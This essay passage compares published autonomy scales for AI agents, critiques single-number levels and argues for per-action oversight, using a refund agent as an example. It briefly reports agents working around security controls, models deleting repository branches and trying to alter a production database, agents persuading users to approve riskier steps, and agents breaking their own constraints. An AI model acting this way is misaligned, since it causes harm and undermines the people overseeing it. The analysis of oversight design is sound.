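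Lee and colleagues put robotic bone milling at Level 3, while *Surgery 4.0*, a review of operating-room technology, puts it at Level 4, along with laser eye surgery. The grades differ even though bone milling should be easy to grade, since bone is rigid, the surgeon tells the robot exactly where it is, and the robot follows a plan that the surgeon has approved. Lee and colleagues look at whether the robot produces a plan for the individual patient, whereas *Surgery 4.0* emphasises that the robot removes tissue by itself. They do not disagree about what happens in the operating room.

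*Performance and Capability Assessment in Surgical Subtask Automation* explains that a technical report on medical equipment avoids the problem by asking separately who generates the options, who selects one, who executes it and who monitors the result. In bone milling, the software generates the options, the surgeon selects one, the robot executes it and the surgeon monitors the result. So even in a controlled environment with a fixed task, a grade is useful only if it depends on something people can check, such as whether a train has a driver.

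The disagreement over bone milling does not matter much yet, because the FDA treats every surgical robot alike. But Lee and colleagues mention speculation that Level 4 robots might need the strictest form of approval in future. A manufacturer would then have good reason to argue that its robot was Level 3.

Trams have clear automation grades, but they run in less predictable surroundings than metros. Wikipedia's *List of driverless train systems* includes a Moscow tram line at GoA3, and Europe's Rail's *From Urban Rail Perspective* (2026) covers trams in a programme that aims for GoA4 by 2030. A tram's grade specifies who has to be on board, but not whether the tram can detect a cyclist in the rain, which is rarely a concern in a metro tunnel.

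A shop can make its refund agent's surroundings more like a metro line, for example by allowing refunds only to the original card, only once per order and never above the price paid. The payment system, not the agent, should enforce these rules, just as a separate protection system limits what a train's driving software can do. The label "pays without approval" would then describe the main risk fairly well. It would be much less informative for an agent that could also write to suppliers and change prices.

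## Published autonomy scales for AI agents

Most scales for AI agents have five or six levels, like the SAE scale for cars, but they don't all measure the same thing. Some grade how much the user still has to do, others how much the model controls the program's course, and others what the agent can do. The same agent can therefore be near the bottom of one scale and near the top of another.

### Five roles for the user

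Feng and colleagues grade an agent by the role it leaves for its user. To show how the level can change while everything else stays the same, they give an example in which a user wants to understand how generative AI has affected the US economy since ChatGPT came out in 2022. At every level, the agent has the same model, which can operate a computer, the same tools for browsing, writing documents and running code, and a computer it shares with the user.

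| Level | User's role | Controls the agent must offer | What happens with the request |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | The user plans, and the agent acts only when the user invokes it or approves | The user looks for reports and data. The agent suggests search terms, summarises reports on demand and completes lines of code |
| 2 | Collaborator | Each can hand work to the other, and both can see the progress | The agent drafts a plan and the user edits it. The agent reads reports while the user analyses data |
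| 3 | Consultant | Ways to give detailed feedback, not just a yes or no | The agent plans and does the work. It asks which topics to explore further and whether its references are reliable |
| 4 | Approver | Approval requests for consequential actions, under conditions the user can adjust | The agent shows its plan but doesn't ask for comments. It asks for passwords and for a yes to the report's format |
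| 5 | Observer | An emergency off-switch | The agent delivers a finished report with its own analysis and charts. The user can only read its activity log |

At Level 2, the user can rewrite the agent's work directly, while at Level 3 they may have to ask the agent to rewrite it. The agent's questions become narrower as the level rises. A Level 3 agent might ask what the user wants from a report, whereas a Level 4 agent picks a format and asks the user to confirm it.

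The levels differ most clearly in how agents handle obstacles. When the Level 2 agent can't read an article because of a paywall, it tells the user, who decides whether the article is worth getting. The Level 4 agent asks for a password at a login screen and ignores articles it still can't open. A Level 5 agent keeps trying until it solves or avoids the obstacle, which is fine if the obstacle is a missing dataset but worrying if it is a security control.

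Feng and colleagues don't think higher levels are better. They recommend Level 1 for high-stakes expert work, and Level 2 when the agent is unreliable at part of a job or the user wants to practise that part. Level 4 suits work with many minor decisions, although an agent that stores its user's passwords is a security risk. They suspect that the risks of Level 5 outweigh its benefits in most cases, since small errors can compound over many steps. Their exceptions are closed environments such as simulations, and work so complex that a user would only introduce mistakes.

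The example only partly supports their claim that autonomy is a design decision separate from capability, because making an agent ask at the right times is harder than making it ask more often. A Level 3 agent has to judge when to consult its user and what that user is likely to know, and a Level 4 agent has to recognise which actions are consequential. In the shop, a developer can simply set the agent to ask before any refund above $100, but asking when the customer's story looks wrong requires the agent to judge the story. Developers can therefore choose freely only among the levels at which the agent would work well, which depend on its capability.

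### Levels that capability unlocks

Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues at Google DeepMind made this dependence part of their scale in *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (2023). They wanted to measure progress towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they describe as AI at least as capable as a human at most tasks. "Emerging" systems, such as the ChatGPT of 2023, are about as good as an unskilled person or somewhat better. A "Competent" system matches at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults, an "Expert" one the 90th and an "Exceptional" one the 99th. A "narrow" system handles one clearly defined set of tasks.

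They then give six levels of autonomy and the capability that would probably "unlock" each.

| Level | The AI's role | Who does what | Capability likely to unlock it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No AI | The human does everything | None |
| 1 | Tool | The human controls the task and automates routine parts | Competent narrow AI |
| 2 | Consultant | The AI does substantial work, but only when a human calls on it | Expert narrow AI or Emerging AGI |
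| 3 | Collaborator | Human and AI coordinate as equals | Expert narrow AI or Competent AGI |
| 4 | Expert | The AI leads, and the human guides it or does subtasks | Expert AGI |
| 5 | Agent | The AI is fully autonomous | Exceptional AGI or superintelligence |

The level names in this scale are easy to confuse with those of Feng and colleagues, who name each level after the user's role instead of the AI's. "Consultant" refers to the AI at Level 2 of this scale, but to the user at Level 3 of theirs.

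The two teams disagree less than they seem to, because Morris and colleagues also hold that capability does not determine autonomy. In their view, designers and users choose among the arrangements that capability makes possible. A driving instructor, for example, might want a car without automation even after self-driving cars are widely available. Morris and colleagues also predict how capable AI must be before each arrangement is likely to succeed and spread.

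For Level 5, that prediction looks too cautious. Morris and colleagues listed autonomous personal assistants as "not yet unlocked" and expected full autonomy to need an Exceptional AGI. But *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 30 products as they stood at the end of 2025 and found business platforms whose agents start when an email arrives or a database changes and then run without human involvement. A refund agent of this kind only has to handle refunds well enough for the shop to leave it running, which doesn't require outperforming 99% of skilled adults at most cognitive tasks.

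An unattended agent that pays fraudulent claims all night could be at Level 5 on Feng and colleagues' scale, where that level provides no way to consult anybody. It would fall short of Level 5 in Morris and colleagues' *Levels of AGI*, which implies that the AI acts as people would want without continuous oversight and consults them when it should.

### An agent that knows when to hand over

Mirsky (2025), in *Artificial Intelligent Disobedience*, makes the agent's judgment about its own limits part of the scale. The six levels extend those for cars to other machines:

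- **Level 0, no autonomy:** A factory arm repeats fixed movements even if the part is missing.
- **Level 1, support:** A grammar checker suggests corrections, and the user accepts or rejects them.
- **Level 2, occasional autonomy:** A robot vacuum cleans a room it has mapped but needs help with new obstacles.
- **Level 3, limited autonomy:** A surgical robot stitches a wound and calls the surgeon if there is unexpected bleeding.
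- **Level 4, full autonomy under constraints:** A warehouse robot manages stock inside a fence, and supervisors can override it.
- **Level 5, full autonomy:** A farming system decides what to plant, water and harvest with no human oversight.

To reach Level 3, an agent must also stop for problems that aren't technical failures. A Level 2 refund agent might stop because the payment tool returned an error. A Level 3 agent would also stop if every tool worked but the customer's photograph showed a different kettle from the one ordered.

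*Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) applied the scale to agents that ran around the clock with email accounts, chat and control of their own virtual machines. The agents could send messages, run commands and manage files by themselves, but the paper placed them at Level 2 because they could not reliably recognise when a task exceeded their competence or when to defer to their owner. Mirsky co-wrote the paper, so this is presumably how the scale is meant to work. However, the agents did refer some unusual or suspicious emails to their owners. The rating therefore depends on how reliably an agent must do this to reach Level 3, and neither paper sets a required success rate.

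Mirsky focuses on when an agent should disobey, as a guide dog does when its handler tells it to walk into traffic. Disobedience takes a different form at each level. A Level 2 agent may refuse an unsafe instruction, and a Level 3 agent may temporarily take control from a person. A Level 4 agent may break one of its own constraints, like a warehouse robot that leaves its fenced area to carry explosives away from a fire. Few shop owners would want the equivalent, an agent that exceeds its refund limit because it thinks a customer deserves the money. Mirsky proposes starting with settings where agents and humans share goals, defining clearly where the agent may act alone, and leaving ultimate control with human designers. Mirsky also warns that people could use an agent's capacity to disobey against its own safeguards.

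### Which scales people use

*Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026), a survey of ways to define and evaluate agents, compares four autonomy scales. Two are those of Morris and Feng. The third, by Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, is based on how much of the work the agent can do, and the fourth is from the OECD. The OECD's four grades, from least to most autonomous, are a system that only makes recommendations, one with a person in the loop, one with a person on the loop, and one with the person out of the loop.

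Feng and colleagues' scale seems to be the most popular for grading products. Staufer and colleagues, who include Feng, applied it to the agents in their index. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) uses it to help sort organisations' in-house agents by risk. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026) also adopts it, but adds a five-level scale for agency because knowing the user's role isn't enough to tell whether an action can be undone. For example, a shop that approves a bank transfer may not be able to get the money back.

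No scale has become a common standard as J3016 did for cars, and matching levels between scales is risky. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's Level 3 agent does most tasks alone but relies on a person for critical decisions. Staufer and colleagues treat this level as equivalent to Feng's Level 2, where user and agent plan and work together, but it seems at least as close to Feng's Level 4, where the user approves consequential actions.

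The sources disagree about whether fully autonomous agents exist. Lassiter and Bent report that none are yet in operation. Staufer and colleagues place Perplexity's Comet web browser at Levels 4 to 5, and the automatically triggered agents of the software company HubSpot at Level 5. Both claims can be true if Lassiter and Bent mean agents that can do every task without oversight, and Staufer and colleagues mean agents that can finish a particular task without a person.

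### One coding agent on nine scales

Anthropic's Claude Code shows how far the scales diverge. By default, it asks for approval before it edits a file or runs a command. In its newer auto mode, classifier models handle those approvals. They are meant to catch dangerous actions the user did not intend, and other actions go ahead without a prompt. The user can stop the agent at any time.

Four more scales are useful for comparison. Mitchell and colleagues (2025), in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, assign higher levels as users provide less input and developers write less of the code. *Separating Capability from Permission* (2026) grades capability from C1 to C5 and lets organisations choose the permitted autonomy separately. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) grades authority from A0, where an agent may only observe, to A4,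 where it may act and delegate to other agents. *The Autonomous Agency Scale* (2026) scores seven kinds of self-directed behaviour from 0 to 5, including whether a system acts without a prompt.

The AI Agent Index places Claude Code at Levels 1 to 4 on Feng's scale, and *Separating Capability from Permission* places the most advanced coding tools at C4. The other placements in the table are based on the scales' definitions, and some are debatable.

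| Scale | What it measures | Claude Code by default | Claude Code in auto mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feng and colleagues | The user's role | 1 by its approvals, 4 by its planning | 4 |
| OECD | Whether a person approves or can stop an action | Low (in the loop) | Medium (on the loop) |
| *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* | Authority to act and delegate | A2 | A3, or A4 if it delegates |
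| Morris and colleagues | The AI's role, as capability allows | 4 | 4 |
| Kasirzadeh and Gabriel | How much of the work the agent can do alone | At least 3 | At least 3 |
| Mirsky | Independence, and from Level 3 the judgment to hand over | 2 or 3 | 2, 3 or 4 |
| Mitchell and colleagues | User input and the model's control of the program | Near the top | Near the top |
| *Separating Capability from Permission* | Capability | C4 | C4 |
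| *The Autonomous Agency Scale* | Self-started activity (one of seven scores) | 1 | 1 |

Switching Claude Code to auto mode clearly changes its rating on only the first three scales, because they depend on who approves its actions. Its rating on scales based on ability barely changes, because the model can do the same work in either mode. It stays high on Mitchell's levels because the model chooses the steps and writes and runs code, even if a person has to approve the code first. *The Autonomous Agency Scale* gives it a low score because it normally waits for a request, however long it works afterwards.

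Feng and colleagues' scale includes user approval at both Level 1 and Level 4. At Level 1, the user makes the plan and the agent waits for permission to act. At Level 4, the agent makes the plan and asks only about consequential actions. Claude Code's default setting fits neither level well because the agent makes its own plan but asks about nearly every change.

On Mirsky's scale, auto mode resembles Level 4, since the agent keeps working and the user can override it. However, Level 3 requires the agent to know when to hand over control. The AI Agent Index notes that Claude Code asks for clarification as needed, but Anthropic has recorded cases where its models did not stop when they should have. One misread an instruction and deleted branches of a shared code repository, and another attempted to alter a production database. If an agent must meet Level 3 before reaching Level 4, auto mode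 may still be at Level 2.

A company that capped its coding agents at "Level 3" would forbid auto mode under Feng's scale, but under *The Autonomous Agency Scale* it would allow almost any agent that waits for a request.

### One level can hide large differences

A product rarely has a single autonomy level. Staufer and colleagues found that ordinary chat in an assistant may be at Level 1 while its research mode is at Levels 3 to 5, so a user may not realise that a request will trigger real actions. *ZGCM-1* (2026), a report by the developers of an AI model, rates AI's role separately in 11 categories of their research and development. It warns that autonomy on a narrow subtask does not imply autonomy across the whole category.

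Even agents at the same level can need very different amounts of human work. *Molecular LLM Agents* (2026), which covers agents for chemistry, therefore suggests reporting a human-intervention rate beside the level:

R = mandatory human approvals ÷ consequential decisions

Suppose two refund agents are both at Feng's Level 4, and each makes 500 consequential decisions a day. One needs approval for 10 of them (2%) and the other for 200 (40%). At two minutes per approval, the first takes 20 minutes of an employee's day and the second takes six hours and 40 minutes.

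### How to test an agent's level

Feng and colleagues acknowledge that there is no established way to evaluate autonomy. Benchmarks measure capability, and reading an agent's code reveals little about how it interacts with people. They propose an "assisted evaluation", in which the tester sets a pass mark and first runs the agent alone. An agent that passes is at Level 5. Otherwise, a standby user approves or rejects its actions in the next round, as at Level 4, then answers its questions, as at Level 3, and so on until it passes. The agent's level corresponds to the least help it needed to pass.

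The result depends heavily on the pass mark, so the same agent can be placed at a different level if the shop tolerates more or fewer mistakes. Say the shop tests its agent on 100 old complaints. The agent gets 88 right alone, 93 with an employee who approves or rejects its proposals, and 97 with one who also answers its questions. It is at Level 5 if the pass mark is 85, Level 4 if it is 90, and Level 3 if it is 95.

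The test also makes an agent's level depend on its capability, which the scale was meant to exclude. A weak agent with no way to receive human input is at Level 5 by design, but it would fail the first round and could not accept help in later ones. A strong agent that asks permission before every step would stall in the first round and pass in the second, which would put it at Level 4. Yet Feng and colleagues use an agent that must consult its user before each action as an example of low autonomy. The test probably measures how much help an agent needs better than it measures how much independence its developer has given it. A shop would want to know both before relying on one of the certificates that Feng and colleagues propose.

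Other methods have similar problems. *The Open Source Economic Index of AI Adoption and Capability* (2026) uses a language model to score an agent's autonomy from a record of its work. Sensibly, steering by the user lowers the score only when it is unnecessary, so a refund agent is not penalised for asking for an order number it could not have known. But the score also depends on whether the agent finished the job. Anthropic measures how long Claude Code works before it stops, and calls this an imperfect proxy because a more capable model may finish the same work sooner. Staufer and colleagues used public information without testing the agents' behaviour experimentally, so their levels mostly reflect how developers describe their products.

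The levels also lack criteria for when an agent should move up or down. *The Digital Apprentice* (2026) identifies this gap in role-based scales and proposes its own conditions for promotion and demotion.

### Approvals that nobody reads

Level 4 is useful only if the approver pays attention. Feng and colleagues ask how to keep users from approving everything automatically, but leave the question open. They also worry that a misaligned agent, one whose aims conflict with its user's, could gradually persuade an inattentive user to approve riskier actions.

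Some products try to save the user's attention by asking less often. Staufer and colleagues found browser agents that request approval only for high-risk steps such as signing in and paying. Claude Code's auto mode gives most of the approver's job to a second model, a classifier. The scale has no role for the classifier, which is not the user because it did not make the original request. An agent's level therefore can't show how well the classifier catches mistakes, although the user's safety in auto mode depends largely on that.

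## The view that autonomy does not fit on one scale

Some critics think even a better set of levels wouldn't solve these problems, because autonomy isn't a single quantity. Military advisers and human factors researchers made this argument about drones, robots and cockpit automation before today's AI agents existed, and most of it applies equally well to an agent that handles refunds.

### Why the Pentagon's advisers rejected levels

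*The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012) recommended that the US Department of Defense abandon "levels of autonomy." The report came from a task force of the Defense Science Board, which advises the Secretary of Defense. The task force wanted the armed forces to use more autonomy, but it reviewed many studies of levels that the department had paid for and found them of little help to designers.

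The task force was mainly worried that planners had turned the levels into development roadmaps, in which each milestone was a more sophisticated computer function. These roadmaps drew attention away from what a machine and its operators could achieve together and, in the task force's view, led to brittle designs that worked in expected conditions but needed extra staff when something unusual happened. Even a drone that flies itself can require a lot of human work. The task force reported that it was not uncommon for 170 people to support one combat air patrol, after commanders began to demand far more coverage than the designers had planned for.

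Levels also suggest that a vehicle stays at one level for a whole mission, although it may follow its route on its own while a person decides where to point the camera. According to the task force, Sheridan's levels were terms for describing how a person and a machine were interacting at a given moment, but planners had misread them as steps of increasing difficulty.

The task force proposed examining three other aspects of each design: which people in the chain of command it helps, how the division of work changes during a mission, and what the design gives up for better performance. One such trade-off is between carrying out a plan efficiently and noticing that the plan no longer fits. For example, a refund agent might correctly settle 60 claims for cracked kettles in a week without anyone learning that the shop had received a bad batch.

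These are good questions for a design review, but the answers don't give a buyer a short description of the system. The task force's account of autonomy is also less radical than its recommendation, because it still describes a single scale, though one without numbers, on a continuum from complete human control to broad delegation with only high-level supervision.

### When ability and freedom do not match

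In *The Seven Deadly Myths of "Autonomous Systems"* (2013), Bradshaw, Hoffman and colleagues endorsed the board's advice and added the more basic objection that people use the word "autonomy" for two different things. One is self-sufficiency, the ability to manage without help, and the other is self-directedness, freedom from outside control. These are roughly capability and permission, respectively. A machine can have plenty of one and little of the other, and each combination causes a different problem.

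| | Low self-sufficiency | High self-sufficiency |
|---|---|---|
| **High self-directedness** | Over-trust: the agent pays refunds alone but often misreads the policy | Poor understanding: the agent pays correctly, but staff can't tell what it is doing or why |
| **Low self-directedness** | Burden: the agent needs so much help that it saves little work | Under-reliance: the agent judges claims well, but an employee still approves every $12 refund |

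A scale that combined the two qualities could give the over-trusted agent and the underused one the same middling grade. The owner could not tell from that grade that the shop should restrict the first agent and give the second more freedom.

NASA's early Mars rovers are the paper's example of under-reliance. They could do more by themselves than NASA allowed, but failure would have been so expensive that a large team of engineers micromanaged them. Giving a system less freedom than it can handle isn't always an error, though, and NASA may have been right to do so because one mistake could have ended the mission.

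Self-sufficiency also depends on the situation. Bradshaw and colleagues point out that a home thermostat works well without supervision but isn't designed to measure outdoor temperatures in Antarctica. Likewise, an agent that handles refunds for kettles may fail on its first claim for a personalised gift. A self-sufficiency grade therefore has to specify both the agent and the job.

This objection applies more to some scales than others. Feng and colleagues try to grade only the user's involvement, not the agent's capability, so they largely keep the two separate. Mirsky's scale combines them, since an agent needs both the freedom to act and the judgment to hand over. Bradshaw and colleagues list seven objections to levels, and some of them, such as the lack of guidance for designers, count against using levels to design products but not against using them to classify finished ones.

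### Two refund agents that nobody can rank

Another of the seven objections is that levels aren't consistently ordinal, so it isn't always clear which of two designs belongs higher on the scale. Under the four stages of Parasuraman and colleagues, human factors researchers agree that one design is more automated than another if its level is at least as high at every stage and higher at one or more. But if one design extends to a later stage and the other has a higher level at an earlier stage, this rule doesn't determine which is more automated.

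Suppose the shop is choosing between two versions of its refund agent. One investigates claims thoroughly and leaves the decision to an employee. The other gives a little help with everything.

| Stage | Investigator | Assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Acquiring information | High: finds the order, photographs and customer history by itself | Low: fetches the records an employee asks for |
| Analysing it | High: works out whether the claim meets the policy | Low: highlights the delivery date and the deadline |
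| Selecting an action | Manual: the employee decides | Low: suggests an amount, which the employee can change |
| Carrying it out | Manual: the employee makes the payment | Low: fills in the payment form for the employee to send |

Adding up the levels doesn't settle which version is more autonomous, because the levels have an order but no agreed distances between them. If "manual" counts as 0, "low" as 1 and "high" as 2, both versions score 4. If "high" counts as 3 instead, the investigator scores 6 and the assistant 4. If "low" counts as 2 and "high" as 3, the assistant scores 8 and the investigator 6. All three scorings keep the levels in the right order, and nothing about the agents makes one scoring more correct than the others.

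Some versions can still be ranked. A third version that investigated like the investigator and also suggested amounts and filled in forms like the assistant would be more automated than either. But three levels at each of four stages allow 81 designs, and the rule can rank only 1,215 of the 3,240 possible pairs (37.5%). It may rank a larger share of pairs of real products, since products that automate a late stage usually automate the earlier ones too.

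Some airlines found that cockpit automation did not fit on one scale. Jamieson and Skraaning, in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, cite a US aviation report on airlines that had started with a strict hierarchy of automation levels. Pilots can switch on the autopilot, the automatic throttle and other features independently, and the combinations don't fall into a single order. After some experience, several airlines dropped the rigid levels and let pilots use whichever combination suited the situation.

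Oil-drilling engineers had a similar experience. One of their technical groups reviewed two well-known sets of levels over five or six meetings. When a speaker at a 2014 workshop asked whether anyone there found the concept useful, nobody said yes. This was only one room of engineers, but they had considered the idea carefully.

Jamieson and Skraaning also faced questions that levels don't cover when they worked on plans for highly automated nuclear plants, such as whether one operator should communicate with the automation or the whole crew should share the job. A shop with three employees and one refund agent has the same question. The agent's level may require approval, but the shop still has to decide who can give it.

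### Profiles with several scores

The usual alternative to a single scale is to rate agents on several dimensions. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) grades agents from 0 to 5 on four dimensions and applies the scheme to four systems. Autonomy is the capacity to act without outside direction. Efficacy combines how much an agent can change its environment with how much that environment matters to people. Goal complexity is how far the agent can break a difficult aim into parts and balance them. Generality is the range of tasks it can do.

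| System | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| ChatGPT-3.5, chat only | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Waymo's driverless car | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 |

AlphaGo and Claude have the same autonomy grade, but AlphaGo can affect only a game. The other columns show the difference, and Kasirzadeh and Gabriel would use each column for a separate decision. An agent with more autonomy needs closer monitoring, and one with more efficacy needs stronger safety measures. Complex goals make it harder to check whether an agent is pursuing the right thing. Generality helps determine whether rules for a single industry are enough.

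The profiles make the ranking problem visible but don't remove it. Under the same rule as before, three of the six pairs can't be ranked. Waymo's car, for example, has more autonomy and efficacy than Claude but less generality.

Efficacy also has a ranking problem, because it combines an agent's degree of control and the type of environment it acts in into one grade. An agent with complete control of a simulated world gets a 3, and so does a robot with minor effects on the physical world. The refund agent is also hard to place. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel define a "mediated" environment as one where a human turns the agent's output into real effects, and a "physical" environment as one with tangible objects. An agent that sends money through a payment system fits neither definition. They describe their efficacy grades as initial guidance that needs more work, and these problems seem like a good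 place to start.

*The Autonomous Agency Scale* scores each of its seven dimensions twice, once for when someone is using the system and once for when it is idle. A refund agent that clears its queue at two every morning would be at Level 2 when idle, because it follows a schedule. One that starts when an email arrives and adapts to what it finds would be at Level 3. An agent reaches Level 4 only if it still starts something of its own after the tester removes every schedule and outside event.

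Scoring each agent both in use and when idle shows differences that a test of working agents would miss. Two task agents, Manus and Hermes, both averaged 2.43 in use, but Manus scored 0.71 when idle and Hermes scored 1.86. Claude Code scored higher than ChatGPT in use (2.29 to 1.57) but lower when idle (0.57 to 0.86).

These figures are fragile. One person rated all six systems, five of them from public documentation. The same person built Airi, the companion program that scored highest in both conditions. The averages also treat the gaps between levels as equal, the same assumption that failed to settle the comparison between the investigator and the assistant. The scale's author acknowledges this and recommends reading the separate scores instead.

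*Agentic Autonomy Levels* (Osmani, 2026), written for programmers who work with agents, uses only two dimensions. Agency is how much a person lets one agent do by itself, and orchestration is how many agents run and who coordinates them. A business might have one agent that settles every claim alone, or ten that each ask for approval before paying. Trust matters most with the single agent, while the group of ten mainly needs someone to keep the requests in order.

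But Osmani combines both dimensions into one ladder from 0 to 5. A single agent gains freedom up to Level 3, and work spreads to many agents at Levels 4 and 5. The ten cautious refund agents would be at Level 1 based on their approvals and Level 4 based on their number. Osmani also advises people to move up one dimension at a time, but they can't plan that using the ladder alone.

### The defence of levels

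Kaber, an engineering professor who had helped develop one set of levels, started a debate with a 2018 position paper in the *Journal of Cognitive Engineering and Decision Making*. Kaber conceded that experiments on levels had produced inconsistent results. Jamieson and Skraaning report that Kaber still wanted to keep levels because they are handy and because human factors researchers have nothing better to offer designers. Kaber (2019), in *Some recent advances in human-automation interaction design methods and future research directions*, proposed making levels more detailed by describing how people respond to each one, and used the SAE levels for cars as an example of a scale to specify further.

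Jamieson and Skraaning replied that after 65 years of unreliable predictions, the concepts were probably at fault. They also denied that critics must supply a replacement before anyone can drop a failed theory. They are right about prediction, since a poor forecast doesn't become useful just because nobody has a better one. But poor predictions don't count against using levels as a shared vocabulary, and Wendling defended the levels for cars on that basis.

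According to Canellas and Haga (2020), Sheridan defended levels by explaining that they were never meant as "a prescription for designing automation", and he criticised US regulators' categories for automated vehicles as unsuited to their context. A summary of the debate in EE World Online quotes his view that dividing work between people and machines may never become a science, and that design will remain mostly a matter of "experience, art, and iterative trial and error". The Defense Science Board read the levels in a similar way.

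Wickens, who developed the four stages with Parasuraman and Sheridan, defended more of the model's original aim. Wickens (2017) argues in *Automation Stages & Levels, 20 Years After* that simpler and more elaborate versions of the model can address some of Kaber's concerns about design. The model describes what people gain and lose as the degree of automation rises. It may therefore help a shop choose between designs when one is clearly more automated than the other, but it can't help with the investigator and the assistant, because neither is more automated overall.

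The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) sides with the defenders. It says that Kaber and Endsley, another researcher on levels, refuted the critics' claims, partly because levels give a formal meaning to "semi-autonomous". "Refuted" is too strong, because a formal meaning helps people discuss the same design but doesn't show that the design is good or how it compares with a very different one.

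### Where one number still works

A single number is reliable when only one thing varies, as with metro lines. If the shop changes only whether an employee approves payments beforehand or can cancel them afterwards, everyone can agree which setting gives the agent more autonomy. A number is also useful for grading a single action or introducing a product.

Limits don't require an overall ranking either. The shop can require approval for every payment above $100 without deciding whether the investigator or the assistant is more autonomous. It can add a separate limit on which customer records an agent may open, and staying well below one limit doesn't loosen the other.

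Totals and averages are much harder to justify, as are comparisons between agents with different jobs. The riskiest use is probably treating the next level as a goal, which worried the Defense Science Board. A manager who has promised to move the refund agent "from Level 3 to Level 4" by spring can keep that promise by removing an approval step, whether or not the agent has improved at judging claims.

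## The view that the task should set the limits

If no single grade describes an agent, its owner can set a limit for each action instead. On this view, an agent's freedom should depend on how much harm a mistake in that action would cause, whether anyone could reverse it, and how easily someone could check the result. In *Intelligent AI Delegation*, a Google DeepMind paper about handing work to AI agents, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) borrow from management theory the principle that no way of organising work is best everywhere. They conclude that the amount of oversight should match the task and change with it.

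### When a check pays

Suppose the shop is deciding whether someone should check a certain kind of refund. Let p be the chance that a refund is harmful, L the loss if it goes out, d the share of harmful refunds that the check catches, and c the cost of one check. Without the check, the shop expects to lose p × L per refund. With it, the shop pays c and still loses (1 − d) × p × L to the errors that get through. The check therefore pays when

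p × L × d > c

For example, if one in 1,000 bulk-order refunds of $5,000 is harmful, the expected loss is $5 per refund. A check that costs $1 and catches 90% of harmful refunds saves an average of $4.50 per refund. If approval fatigue cuts the catch rate to 13.6%, the check saves only $0.68, which is less than it costs, because it has to catch 20% of harmful refunds to break even.

The shop would still save more by repairing a weak check than by dropping it. Checks and losses together cost $5.32 per refund with the weak check, $5.00 with no check and $1.50 with the good one. Dropping the weak check saves 32 cents per refund, while repairing it saves $3.82. The rule is also based only on averages, so a shop that would go bankrupt from a single $5,000 loss has reason to pay for checks that fail the rule.

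The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), guidance from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), similarly treats risk as depending on how likely an error is and how much harm it would do. An error is more likely when the task is complex, the agent can choose its own steps, or it is exposed to outside data. The harm is greater when the agent can access sensitive data, change records or take irreversible actions.

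The catch rate is probably the easiest number to get wrong, especially when the checker is another AI model. A second model might check a refund for a few cents but overlook the same errors as the agent, because the two learned from similar data. Ghanem proposes measuring this with a ratio:

ρ = share of the agent's own errors that the checker misses ÷ share of independently planted errors that it misses

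If the ratio ρ is 1, the agent and the checker fail independently. If a checker misses 10% of planted errors but ρ is 4, it misses 40% of the agent's own errors, and the check is worth $3.00 instead of $4.50. Ghanem cites an experiment in which combining different models improved reliability by less than half as much as it would have if the models failed independently. The shop should therefore test a checker on the agent's actual mistakes.

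### What the ability to undo is worth

The loss L depends on whether the shop can reverse the action. If r is the chance that somebody notices the error and reverses it in time, and u is the cost of doing so, the expected loss from a harmful action falls to

(1 − r) × L + r × u

Suppose the shop holds each $5,000 refund for a day and cancels 90% of the harmful ones, at $20 per cancellation. The average loss from a harmful refund falls to $518, so even a perfect check beforehand would be worth only 52 cents. If the shop notices only half of the harmful refunds in time, the average loss is $2,510 and the 90% check is worth $2.26, so it is worthwhile again. Being able to undo a mistake helps only if someone notices it, and customers rarely complain about refunds they shouldn't have received.

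Verifiability affects the other side of the rule by raising d and lowering c. The payment system can compare every refund with the price paid at almost no cost, but it can't check whether the kettle's lid was cracked. Tomašev and colleagues suggest dividing a task until someone or something can verify each part. Here, software can check the amount and a warehouse worker can confirm the return, so an employee has to judge only the doubtful claims. They also accept that some tasks are too small, certain and short to justify elaborate checks.

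### A limit for each kind of action

Ghanem uses these considerations to set a maximum level of autonomy for each class of action. To consequence, reversibility and verifiability, Ghanem adds two more criteria. The first is whether the decision has to be made faster than a competent person could review it. If so, the options are to let the machine act within preset limits or not to automate the action. The second is whether an adversary can influence what the agent sees.

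Ghanem wrote the rule for software security. Applied to the shop, it gives limits like these:

| Action | Reasons | Most autonomy allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Sort complaints by order date | Low harm, easy to undo, easy to check, hard for a customer to manipulate | Out of the loop |
| Refund $12 this evening for a kettle the warehouse has inspected | The same, except that customers may try to cheat | On the loop |
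| Refund $900 at once for a coffee machine the warehouse has inspected | High harm and hard to undo | In the loop |
| Refund $900 on the strength of a photograph | High harm and no independent check | The agent only advises |
| Raise the agent's refund limit | Changes the limits themselves | A person always decides |

Ghanem's rule can be stricter than the cost rule. A customer could fake a photograph of a $12 kettle, and the shop has no independent way to check it, so under Ghanem's rule the agent may only advise on that refund too. Yet if 2% of such claims are false and an employee catches three in four of those, a check costs 67 cents and saves an average of only 18 cents. Ghanem's strictness makes more sense where attackers look for unguarded actions and repeat them. If fraudsters learned that a photograph was enough, and more than about 7% of claims were false, checking would also be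 worthwhile under the cost rule.

### The operating envelope

Limits on single actions don't settle where and when the agent may act. Carmakers specify this with an operational design domain, the conditions for which they designed a feature. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (2026) adapts the idea to agents built on language models and adds that the domain should cover what is permitted as well as what is possible. For example, a robot may be able to cross a crowded hospital corridor at an hour when hospital policy forbids it. The system's safety guarantees apply only within the domain.

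For a software agent, the equivalent is its operating envelope. The figures in this one are illustrative:

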